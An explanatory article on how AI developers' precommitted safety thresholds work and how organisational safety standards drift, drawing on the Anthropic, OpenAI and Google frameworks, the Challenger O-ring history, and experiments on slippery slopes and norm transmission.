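# Precommitted thresholds and gradual drift in organisational safety decisions

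## What a precommitted safety threshold is

A precommitted safety threshold is a limit that an organisation sets before a case arises, along with what it will do if the limit is reached. For example, an airline might ground any aircraft with a crack above a certain length, or a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) might promise to hold back any model with a certain dangerous ability until certain protections are in place. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first policy of this kind in September 2023, and other large developers have since published theirs. The decisions these policies cover are now frequent and public. On 30 September 2026, Google temporarily withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Two months later, Anthropic paused the general release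 of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

In a hypothetical example of such a decision, a developer has finished a model and plans to launch it on Thursday, but doesn't yet know whether it could help someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of biology make a known pathogen. The safety team asked two small groups of volunteers to plan the laboratory work, one with the model and one with only a search engine. The group with the model did somewhat better, but the difference could be due to chance. One outside biologist read the transcripts and concluded that the model had helped, while another thought a good textbook would have helped as much. A larger trial would take six weeks, and a rival will launch a comparable model on Monday.

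If the people in the room judge the case afresh, they have to weigh the trial, the six weeks, the rival, the revenue, the good the model would do, and the fact that the previous model also had a slightly worrying result and no harm followed. These are all reasonable things to consider. But the evidence of danger is vague, while the length of the delay is known to the day, and whatever the group decides, nobody can later point to a promise it broke.

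Now suppose the company had committed in writing a year earlier that, if it could not rule out that a model gives a novice meaningful help with a known pathogen, it would not release the model until filters blocked that help and outside testers had failed to break them. The group would have much less to discuss. The trial does not rule out meaningful help, so the launch waits for the filters. The rival's date does not affect the decision, because the people who wrote the commitment left rivals out of it, before they could know which rival or which quarter it would be.

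Much still depends on the wording. If the company had written "if a model gives a novice meaningful help", the group would have been free to launch after the same trial, since nobody has shown that the model gives such help. The original threshold may also be a bad one, because the model may be harmless and the delay unnecessary. Real tests can be as ambiguous as the invented trial. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automated AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

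A threshold's trigger is the finding that counts as reaching it. "Has the capability" and "cannot be ruled out" are two triggers for the same danger, and a developer that adopts "cannot be ruled out" will stop more often. The deciding group is the set of people who make a given safety decision. Its membership can change between decisions, so "the company decided" may refer to different people in spring and in autumn. Risk tolerance is the highest level of risk that a person or group will accept in exchange for the benefits on offer. Two members of the group can interpret the biology trial in the same way and still disagree about Thursday's decision, because one would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster for such a useful model and the other would not. Drift is the gradual loosening of a safety standard through steps that each look small. If the group launches a model after an ambiguous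 trial this year, doing so becomes normal, and launching after a slightly worse trial next year looks like only a small change.

### The parts of a working threshold

"We will not release dangerous models" is a limit set in advance, but it is too vague to settle an argument about a particular release. A threshold that can settle one needs a defined line, a test for whether it has been crossed, a consequence if it has, a rule for amending the threshold, a policy on competitors and an enforcer.

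The line and the test are easy to confuse. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the line in words, as what a model could help somebody do or could do alone. The test begins with automated evaluations, for which OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance. These are scores that suggest a model may have reached the line. If the test is badly chosen, a model can pass it while well over the line, or fail it while still under the line.

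The consequence has to be an act that other people can check, such as adding a filter or halting a training run. If the commitment is only to take "appropriate care", the group will have to repeat the whole argument on the day of the decision. A rule for amendment is necessary because companies learn things and some thresholds will turn out to be in the wrong place. The rule sets who may move the threshold and how much notice they must give, so that the deciding group cannot move it at the last minute. The policy on competitors sets out in advance how the group will respond to the argument that a rival will launch anyway, which it is sure to hear. The enforcer is someone outside the deciding group who can stop the launch, or at least impose a heavy penalty for a breach.

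Developers' published policies cover these parts unevenly. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares twelve companies' policies. All twelve have provisions on accountability and on updating the policy, while eight set out conditions for halting development plans. These counts don't show how strict the provisions are. An update rule, for example, can be strict or merely promise an occasional review of the policy.

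### If-then commitments

Thresholds for AI models usually take the form of an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place. X is a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer says stronger protection is required. Y is a set of measures that reduce the risk from the model, such as security controls against theft, filters against misuse, and monitoring. The published policy that links the two is called a safety framework.

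Developers find X by working backwards from a harm. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) traces the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then sets the threshold at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause it. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks an area of capability most closely only if five conditions hold: there is a plausible causal path to such harm, tests can measure the capability, the harm would be severe, people could not already do the same with older tools (those of 2021, for example), and the damage would be immediate or irreparable. Capability thresholds are attractive because a developer can look for the capability before release, whereas the harm would appear only afterwards.

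A conditional threshold restrains a developer only when a model reaches it, and otherwise permits the developer to proceed. If a model reaches none of Google's capability levels, Google deems its risk acceptable for further development and deployment. Developers therefore have to apply the heaviest safeguards only to models capable enough to need them, which is probably one reason companies have been willing to adopt such thresholds.

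A problem arises when a model reaches a capability threshold before anyone has worked out the safeguards it requires. For its most dangerous level of capability, OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

### Three frameworks and their thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set a threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons, so the three are convenient to compare.

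Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Three more thresholds cover novel chemical or biological weapons, AI systems that might carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Beside each threshold are two columns. The first gives the company's own plan, which it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do. For the first threshold, the plan is to maintain or improve existing protections, including filters that are hard to trick, access controls for trusted users, and rewards for outsiders who find a way round the filters. The second column gives recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally,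 a change from earlier versions of the policy. The company's binding commitments are therefore in the first column, which is often the milder of the two.

This is version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on a page updated on 2 December. The company also plans a policy on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

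OpenAI tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two levels, High for models that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm and Critical for models that open unprecedented ones. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". OpenAI must then have strong security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before releasing the model externally. Critical models also need safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them. The framework dates from April 2025, but OpenAI (2026) wrote in May 2026 that it "remains the foundation" of the company's approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI applied the framework in August, when it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber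 capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

Google's main thresholds are its Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it "provides low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", resulting in additional expected harm on a severe scale. Uplift means extra ability to do damage. In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds meant to catch harm that is significant but not severe. It also uses "alert thresholds", early signals that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Once a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google releases it only after an internal review of the remaining risk. The review includes a safety case, which is a structured argument that the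 risk is acceptable. Google also recommends a level of security for the model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. But it may proceed below that level if it "otherwise" assesses the security as adequate, which leaves much of the decision to judgement at the time. Google still uses the critical levels, and assessed its newest model against them in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026.

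OpenAI measures a model's help to novices relative to the tools available in 2021, and Google measures added harm relative to a world without generative AI. If each model were compared with last year's instead, almost every new model would add only a little, and these small increases could add up to a large one without a company ever meeting its own definition of meaningful help. A baseline with a fixed date prevents this kind of drift. Anthropic names no baseline for the simpler weapons, but for novel ones it gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example.

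All three companies also set a threshold for AI that can do AI research, because it could make every other danger arrive sooner. Their thresholds are similar, but they attach different consequences to crossing them.

| | Where the line is | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation | Security research projects, comprehensive logs of AI development, alignment assessments, and published risk reports with outside review |
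| OpenAI (Critical) | A superhuman research agent, or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google | A model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | A recommended security level far above the one for weapons, which Google says the whole field must adopt |

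Only OpenAI commits to stopping when its threshold is crossed, and it writes the standard for ending the stop. Anthropic promises to delay development in certain competitive situations and keeps the freedom to pause in others. OpenAI's Critical level therefore fully meets the definition of a precommitted threshold at the start of this section, while Anthropic's line for automated research works mainly as a promise to prepare and disclose.

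### Who decides

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the test results, decides whether to treat a threshold as crossed, and then judges the safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others. OpenAI asks it to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects these recommendations, so the group has no veto, even though it knows the evidence best. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

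At Anthropic, experts draft a risk report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff in charge of the policy, then make "the ultimate determination" on the assessment and on any plans for development or release. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, afterwards. However, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead rests largely on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer not only apply the threshold but also propose changes to the policy, although the board must approve those changes in consultation with the trust.

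Google is less clear about who accepts risk. Its framework leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming one. Its other publications give part of the answer. Google (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases, complemented by an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most tasks.) Google DeepMind (2025) earlier described an AGI Safety Council, led by its co-founder Shane Legg, which recommends safety measures and works with an internal Responsibility and Safety Council. The Launch Review forum looks like the body that accepts or refuses the risk of a release, but Google does not state this in the framework, so an outsider who reads it cannot tell whose risk tolerance will decide a close case.

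## How a standard slips when each decision starts from the last

An organisation's safety standard can slip even if the same people make every decision and none of them becomes more willing to take risks. If the developer with the ambiguous biology trial has no written threshold, and it launches the model without any harm following, its decision-makers will tend to judge the next model's trial by whether it looks much worse than the last one. They are then asking whether a model is about as safe as the previous one instead of whether it is safe enough, even though nobody has proposed a new standard.

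When a group accepts a small exception and nothing bad happens, the exception becomes the baseline for judging the next request. This process is a ratchet, because loosening the standard is easier than tightening it. Someone who wants a little more latitude only has to show that the new case resembles the last one. Restoring the old standard means arguing that the last exception was a mistake, even though it turned out well.

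Small increases in accepted risk can add up. Suppose a group starts by accepting a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster per launch, and lets each launch carry up to 5% more risk than the one before. After twenty increases of 5%, the accepted risk has grown by a factor of 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65, to roughly 1 in 377. The group might well have refused that level if somebody had proposed it at the start.

Even if every launch used the full allowance, the chance of at least one disaster in the series would be only about 3.4%. The group would most likely see twenty good results in a row while its risk nearly tripled, and each good result would look like a reason to allow the next step. Real organisations can rarely measure their risk this finely, which makes it more tempting to compare each decision with the last.

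### The Challenger O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The shuttle used two solid rocket boosters, each built from stacked steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments against hot gas, the second as a backup to the first. On Challenger's last flight, a joint in the right booster failed. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) traced the history of that joint back to the 1970s.

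The original standard was strict. Neither NASA nor Thiokol, which made the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the O-rings at all. In a 1977 test, the joint they sealed bent open under pressure, although the design analysis had predicted it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". NASA and Thiokol kept the basic design, with thicker shims and larger O-rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches, and nobody mentioned it at the top-level readiness review for the next flight.

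In December 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that the backup ring might not seal once the joint had opened, and reclassified the joint as one whose failure could destroy the vehicle. NASA's rules required systems of this kind to survive a single failure. A senior official waived the rule for the joint in March 1983, about a week before the next launch. Several managers still believed the backup would work in all but the worst cases.

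Two O-rings came back eroded in February 1984. Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal, which left a margin of about 5%. NASA approved the next flight "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion", so the standard had changed from no damage to damage within a limit.

The damage was also becoming more common, partly because of a safety measure. Technicians checked the seals in each joint with compressed air, and NASA had raised the test pressure to 200 pounds per square inch. The air blew holes in the putty that shielded the O-rings, and the holes focused hot gas on the rubber. Only one of the first nine flights had shown a problem with an O-ring between segments, compared with six of the next fifteen, after the change. Witnesses from both organisations told the Commission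 that they had known of the connection.

The launch of January 1985 was the coldest yet, with the joints at 53°F (12°C). Hot gas got past primary O-rings in both boosters and, for the first time, heated a backup ring. Thiokol's engineers noted that cold made this more likely, but the company concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". The engineers' 18-page analysis had shrunk to a single chart that left out temperature by the time it reached the top-level review.

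Three months later, a primary O-ring in a nozzle joint failed to seal at all. The gas eroded it by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and eroded the backup too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a "launch constraint", a formal bar on flying until engineers had resolved the problem or justified going ahead. This came close to a precommitted threshold, but Mulloy could also waive it, and he did so for six launches in a row. The officials above him did not know that the constraint existed. Five days before Challenger's last flight, staff mistakenly recorded the problem as closed, so the constraint never came up in the final review.

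### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the launch site would fall far below freezing overnight. Their tests had shown that cold slows an O-ring's return to shape after compression. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. In a conference call that evening, they recommended against launching below 53°F. The Commission put the temperature of the joints at launch the next morning at 31°F.

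Even the engineers arguing for caution started from what NASA had already accepted. They took the figure of 53°F from the coldest previous launch, when gas had got past the seals in both boosters.

George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said that he was "appalled" at Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch criterion the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing ones. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. A senior vice president then told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". When the call resumed, Thiokol recommended launching.

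Normally the contractor had to prove that it was ready, but Lund later testified that the burden of proof had switched without his noticing: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that nobody could have met the reversed burden, because five of the joints held even on the fatal flight. The officials with final authority never heard about the dispute. The launch director testified that he would not have launched at 31°F if he had known about the 53°F limit, and that he would have expected to find such a limit in the written launch criteria.

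### Gamblers or believers

Feynman described NASA's decisions as "a kind of Russian roulette", in which officials lowered the standard a little because they had got away with it last time. The sociologist Diane Vaughan saw the same events differently in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published 1996). "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'", she wrote in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Engineers had analysed the damage, later missions had succeeded, and the people involved had become convinced that it was safe to fly. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She told Times Higher Education, in *Risk in the rules*, that conduct outsiders see as deviant "can become normal and acceptable to people inside the organisation".

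The remedy depends on who is right. More careful managers would have solved the problem if NASA's managers were knowingly gambling, but careful people could make the same mistakes if they sincerely believed the joint was safe. The testimony mostly favours Vaughan. The official who signed the 1983 waiver said that people in the programme considered the booster "one of the least worrisome things we had", and Boisjoly himself had been comfortable with flying in normal conditions. But the Commission heavily criticised the failure to tell senior officials about the launch constraint, and sincere belief doesn't excuse that failure. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after what Vaughan's publisher describes as a similar decision-making process.

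### Why the steps tend to go the same way

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial accidents in Denmark, tried to explain why small changes in practice tend towards danger rather than tightening and loosening standards at random. He pictured work within a space with three boundaries. Beyond one the organisation goes broke, beyond another the staff have more work than they will accept, and beyond the third the work is no longer safe.

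People constantly vary how they work within this space, and Rasmussen compared these variations to the random movements of gas molecules. But managers push for lower costs and workers look for ways to save effort, and both pressures move work away from the first two boundaries and towards the third. People feel these pressures every day but may not find the safety boundary until they cross it. A developer whose rival will launch on Monday is under the first kind of pressure.

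Backup protections can hide how far an organisation's safety standards have slipped. If a plant has several independent defences and someone disables one, nothing visible happens, so the shortcut looks harmless. How safe it is depends on whether people in other departments have weakened the other defences. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, in Belgium, in 1987. Decisions about the ship's design, cargo, passengers and timetable, and about the harbour, had each saved some time or money, and no one could see their combined effect. He thought that if one mistake had not set off such an accident, another probably would have.

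Rasmussen thought that safety campaigns counteract drift only for as long as somebody keeps them up. Widening the safety margin may not help for long either, because people under pressure tend to use it up. He preferred to identify the boundary of safe operation explicitly and make it visible to the people working near it.

*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces this drift. The simulation shows that Rasmussen's account is coherent, but not how often real organisations drift this way. His examples can't establish that either, because he drew them from accidents, and an organisation that drifts and then corrects itself is rarely investigated.

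### Experiments on gradual change

Experiments can in principle separate the effect of gradual change from other influences in an organisation. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) showed 76 people photographs of jars that each held about $10 in pennies and asked them to approve or reject estimates of the amount. Half the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then estimates of about $14 for six. The others saw the estimates climb by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. Both groups therefore judged identical estimates in the last six rounds.

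To approve an estimate, participants had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the truth. They earned 4% of every estimate they approved, but a computer checked one decision in ten and charged them $5 if they had approved a bad estimate. Approving a bad $14 estimate thus earned 56 cents and carried an average penalty of 50 cents, so participants had a small incentive to approve it.

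People who saw the gradual climb approved 52% of the inflated estimates, compared with 24% for people who saw the sudden jump. In a second study, with 74 participants, the figures were 43% and 12%. Participants in that study then made their own estimates and were paid for accuracy. Their estimates averaged $11.14 in the gradual group and $10.23 in the other group, which suggested that a gradual climb changes what people believe as well as what they approve.

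The finding has not held up. In February 2025 Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers account for the data behind their joint papers, that he had taken part in a direct replication of one of the studies, which did not confirm the original results. He no longer stands by the paper's claims. He also reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he never had the raw data. Its results should carry little or no weight as evidence for drift.

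Welsh and colleagues, in *The Slippery Slope* (2015), studied people's own cheating. Participants disposed of their worksheets before leaving the room, but a code number on the worksheets and answers let the researchers match them later and identify who had cheated. Participants whose opportunities to cheat started small and grew cheated at double the rate of people in the other conditions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*. The researchers attribute this to moral disengagement, in which people justify a small wrong to themselves and, after several such justifications, find it easy to commit a large one. The effect shrank when the researchers put participants in a vigilant frame of mind, which psychologists call a "prevention focus", according to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *the slippery slope is all downhill*.

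This is some evidence for the mechanism, but cheating for money differs from misjudging a risk. Participants in such a study know they are breaking the rule. The managers who accepted O-ring erosion had reviews, calculations and signed waivers to support their decisions. The case for drift in organisations rests much more on histories like Challenger's than on laboratory studies.

### Hindsight, learning and luck

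The weakness of histories is that anyone who knows the ending can pick out the steps that led to it. Other parts of the shuttle could also have destroyed it, and engineers may have written equally worried memos about parts that never failed. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, reports the Commission's conclusion that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous, but "should have known" is an easy judgement to make after an accident. Rasmussen similarly argued that an investigator can nearly always find someone to blame for breaking a rule, because workers almost never follow instructions to the letter. That is why civil servants can strike by "working-according-to-rules".

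The Challenger case depends less on hindsight than most, because so much of the evidence dates from before the accident. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned in writing that a failure like the one in the nozzle could happen in a joint between segments and kill people. The temperature data were also available before the launch, but the night before, managers compared only the flights with damaged O-rings and saw no pattern, since damage had occurred in both cold and warm weather. When the Commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above, and on all four at 63°F or below. Thiokol's engineers had raised temperature as a concern a year before the accident, so the Commission didn't need to know about the accident to choose it as the variable.

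Relaxing a standard is sometimes the right response to evidence, because people who set a limit before they understand a system may set it too strictly. Thiokol had cut 0.125 inches out of O-rings and found that they still sealed, which was a reason to tolerate moderate erosion. But those tests took place at ordinary temperatures, so they gave little support to a launch near freezing. The erosion of 0.171 inches in 1985 was evidence for a stricter standard, because it showed that the calculated maximum was wrong for that joint. The astronaut Sally Ride, another member of the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that it should have cast doubt on the calculation for the other joints as well. Mulloy answered that engineers had blamed a leak test at too low a pressure and had since raised the pressure. An organisation that was learning from its results would have become stricter after a surprise like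 that, at least until it had checked the explanation. Whether bad surprises lead to stricter standards is also a useful test when an organisation rewrites a whole policy.

A run of successes is a much weaker reason to relax a standard. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, an event that has not happened in *n* independent trials could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. If the chance of disaster in each trial is *p*, the chance of no disaster in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

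Mulloy's 24 successful flights were therefore compatible with losing about one shuttle in eight. NASA would have needed about 3,000 flights without a loss to show in this way that the risk was below 1 in 1,000. If a developer has released twenty AI models without a catastrophe, that record alone rules out only a risk above about 15% per release. The calculation also assumes that every trial is alike. Challenger's last launch was 22°F colder than any before it, and a new AI model is usually more capable than earlier models, so the earlier successes are even weaker evidence of safety.

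Near misses are more frequent than disasters, so an organisation can learn from them sooner. None of the first 24 shuttle flights ended in disaster, but seven had heat damage in the joints between booster segments.

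## What changes when the people deciding change

A standard can also move because the people who apply it change, even if nobody becomes more tolerant of risk. Suppose seven people, with one at each level of risk tolerance from 1 to 7, decide on launches by majority vote. Each votes for any launch whose risk is no higher than their own tolerance. A launch with a risk of 4 gets four votes and goes ahead, while a launch with a risk of 5 gets only three. The group's standard is therefore the median tolerance, 4.

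Now the two most cautious members leave, and two people with a tolerance of 6 replace them. The tolerances become 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 6 and 7. The old group would have rejected a launch with a risk of 5 by four votes to three, and the new one approves it by five to two, though nobody has changed their mind. The median has risen from 4 to 6, and half of that rise came from the departures alone, since the median of the five who stayed was 5.

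A stricter voting rule would not have prevented the shift. The standard would have gone from 2 to 4 if six of the seven had to agree, and from 1 to 3 if all seven did.

### Random turnover and the ratchet

In that example the newcomers were bolder than the people they replaced, but drift can happen without this. Suppose turnover is equally likely to make a group more or less cautious, and five successive groups have median tolerances of 4, 3, 5, 2 and 4. If each group applied its own tolerance, the standard would rise and fall but finish where it began. But if no group reverses an earlier group's relaxation, the standard goes 4, 4, 5, 5, 5. It ends at the highest tolerance of any group, and the caution of the second and fourth groups has no effect.

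The size of the effect depends on how many groups there are. Suppose each group's median is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and 7, whatever the last one was. The average median is 4, but the expected value of the highest among *n* groups is 1 + 6*n*/(*n* + 1), which is 6 after five groups and about 6.7 after twenty. The chance that the *n*th group is the most tolerant so far is only 1/*n*, so relaxations become rarer with time. Over twenty groups, there would be two or three relaxations after the first group, with long periods between them when the standard looked stable.

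This kind of drift is limited because the standard can't rise above the tolerance of the boldest group to hold power, whereas the compounding 5% increases described earlier have no such limit. Real turnover is also usually slower than this, since most members stay from one decision to the next. Organisations sometimes tighten a standard too, especially after an accident, which would produce less drift than these figures suggest.

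### When members can foresee their successors

People who expect their successors to go further have a reason to hold back. Economists have studied this with models in which a vote also affects who will vote next. Roberts (1999) developed an early one in *Dynamic voting in clubs*, which covers bodies whose members decide on their own membership, such as NATO, trade unions and workers' cooperatives. He showed that, under plausible conditions, majority voting in these bodies can reach an equilibrium even though each decision can change the electorate.

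Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin generalised the idea in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012). In their model, each arrangement of a society determines how well off everyone is and who has the power to change the arrangement. One of their examples is an absolute monarchy whose elite would prefer a constitutional monarchy. But the middle class would then hold power and move on to full democracy, which the elite likes least, so a far-sighted elite keeps the absolute monarchy.

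The same reasoning applies to a safety standard. Suppose the standard is 4 and the median member prefers 5. Raising it means opening a new product division, whose managers will join the deciding group and push the standard to 7 from the next year on. For the median member, a year at 4 is worth 8 points, a year at 5 is worth 10, and a year at 7 is worth 3. Let δ be the weight this member gives next year relative to this one. Keeping the standard at 4 is worth 8/(1 − δ), and raising it to 5 is worth 10 + 3δ/(1 − δ). Keeping it at 4 is better whenever δ is above 2/7, so a median member who gives next year at least a third of the weight of this year should refuse the increase.

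In the model, an arrangement is stable if nobody with the power to change it prefers another stable arrangement. Standard 4 is stable here only because standard 5 is unstable. If the group could make 5 a permanent ceiling, the median member would gladly accept it. A credible limit can therefore allow a useful relaxation as well as prevent a harmful one. This leaves aside whether today's members have any right to bind their successors.

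These results depend on strong assumptions. There is a fixed, finite set of people and arrangements, and everyone knows what the others want and who would hold power under each arrangement. Members care enough about the future. Two separate coalitions can't both have the power to act at once, and preferences don't run in a circle, with a majority preferring B to A, C to B and A to C. There are no unexpected events from outside.

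A company deciding on launches doesn't meet these conditions well. Resignations come as a surprise, recruiters don't usually select for risk tolerance, and approving a model rarely settles who will judge the next one. The brake that Acemoglu and his colleagues describe probably works best for large changes, such as a merger or a new board, where members can see who will gain power. It would do little against ordinary staff turnover.

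### How newcomers learn a standard

The discussion so far assumes that newcomers arrive with a fixed tolerance of their own. In reality they also learn from the people already there, so a standard might survive a complete change of membership.

Jacobs and Campbell tested this in 1961 using the autokinetic effect, an illusion in which a stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move. In their laboratory, people left to themselves estimated the movement at about 4 inches. The researchers placed confederates in the groups who claimed to see 15 or 16 inches. After each round of judgements, a newcomer replaced one member, until no confederates remained. The version with the most confederates started with three of them and one real participant, so the fourth "generation" was the first without any.

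The exaggerated estimates outlived everyone who had started them (Kashima, 2014, *How can you capture cultural dynamics?*). But they fell steeply, and starting with more confederates made little clear difference. Jacobs and Campbell argued that each newcomer gave estimates slightly closer to the natural figure than the older members did, and then became an older member for the next newcomer to copy. They concluded that social influence alone could not sustain an arbitrary tradition against "continuous spontaneous innovation in a natural direction" (quoted in Caldwell and Eve, 2014, *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution*).

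A later experiment by MacNeil and Sherif, in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, measured how much the starting point matters. Boys aged 16 to 19 sat in groups of four, and each gave 30 estimates aloud per generation. Groups without confederates settled on a range of about 2 to 8 inches. The confederates gave estimates of 9 to 15 inches in some groups and 15 to 21 inches in others. The table shows how many of the group's estimates still fell within the confederates' range after the last confederate had left.

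| Generation without confederates | Range of 9–15 inches | Range of 15–21 inches |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 91% | 63% |
| 2nd | 83% | 28% |
| 4th | 72% | 5% |
| 6th | 37% | 1% |
| 8th | 27% | 2% |

The more extreme norm fell so fast that by the fourth generation it was below the moderate one, with an average estimate of 8.2 inches against 9.9. Each condition had only two groups, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between the conditions is large. If safety standards behave similarly, a very strict one could end up looser than a moderate one after enough turnover, because newcomers find it too far from what they would have chosen.

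Weick and Gilfillan (1971) used a task closer to office work. Three men, who could not communicate, each chose a number from 0 to 10, and the three numbers had to add up to a target. At least 25 procedures would work, and the experimenters assigned each group an easy or a complicated one. They also taught the group's procedure to every newcomer. Over 11 generations, the groups with an easy procedure kept it, even though others were just as easy. MacNeil and Sherif report that the groups with a complicated procedure had switched to something simpler by the fourth generation.

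The groups abandoned the procedures that took effort to follow. Arbitrariness alone doesn't explain this, because both kinds of procedure were arbitrary. A threshold that delays launches may be abandoned for the same reason, since it is burdensome to follow every time it applies. Groups dropped the complicated procedures even with explicit instruction, which suggests that giving each new executive a copy of the policy won't be enough.

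### When the reasons are forgotten

One set of experiments found that a threshold can strengthen once the reasons for it are lost. This is surprising, because knowing why a limit exists helps people defend it when somebody points out its drawbacks, and helps them tell a harmless exception from a dangerous one.

Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025), in *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, told participants about imaginary creatures called Glerks, for whom some action was unsafe, such as eating purple berries that were poisonous to them. Participants wrote down what a Glerk parent would tell a child, and the next participants learned about the Glerks only from what they had written. Over four generations the explanations tended to drop out, leaving bare instructions such as "Don't eat the purple berries". As the reasons disappeared, the advice turned into a rule, with agreement that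 the action was forbidden rising from 3.48 to 4.32 on a six-point scale.

However, nobody in that study wanted the berries. Weick and Gilfillan's participants found their rule inconvenient and dropped it. The two studies suggest that people can keep following a rule after the reasons for it are gone, as long as following it is easy. A safety threshold may go unchallenged for years while every model is well below it, then come under attack the first time it would delay a product. By then, few of the people who remember the reasons for it may still be there.

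Uncertainty about results may help a standard to last. In Caldwell and Eve's experiment, people built towers from spaghetti and modelling clay after seeing photographs of the previous two towers in their chain, and earned 50 pence for every 10 centimetres of height. Each chain started with one of two designs. The researchers told half the participants that their tower would have to survive structural tests before being measured, although no tests took place. These participants copied their predecessors more closely, and the towers of the third to fifth builders still had recognisable features of the original design. In the other chains, resemblance to the original had fallen to chance by then.

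It is similarly hard for an AI developer to tell what a safety threshold has achieved, which might make newcomers reluctant to change it. But the threshold's cost in delayed revenue is easy to predict, whereas in the tower experiment the drawbacks and benefits of a new design were equally uncertain. Copying also preserved the worse of the two designs just as well as the better one, so a standard that survives many changes of staff is not necessarily good.

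How an organisation presents itself to newcomers also affects whether its norms last. In 1977, Zucker repeated Jacobs and Campbell's experiment but told some participants to think of the group as something like an office, which stays the same as people retire and others replace them. According to Kashima, this strengthened the transmission of the norm. A named post with written duties, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, may therefore preserve a standard better than an informal group of colleagues who happen to care about it.

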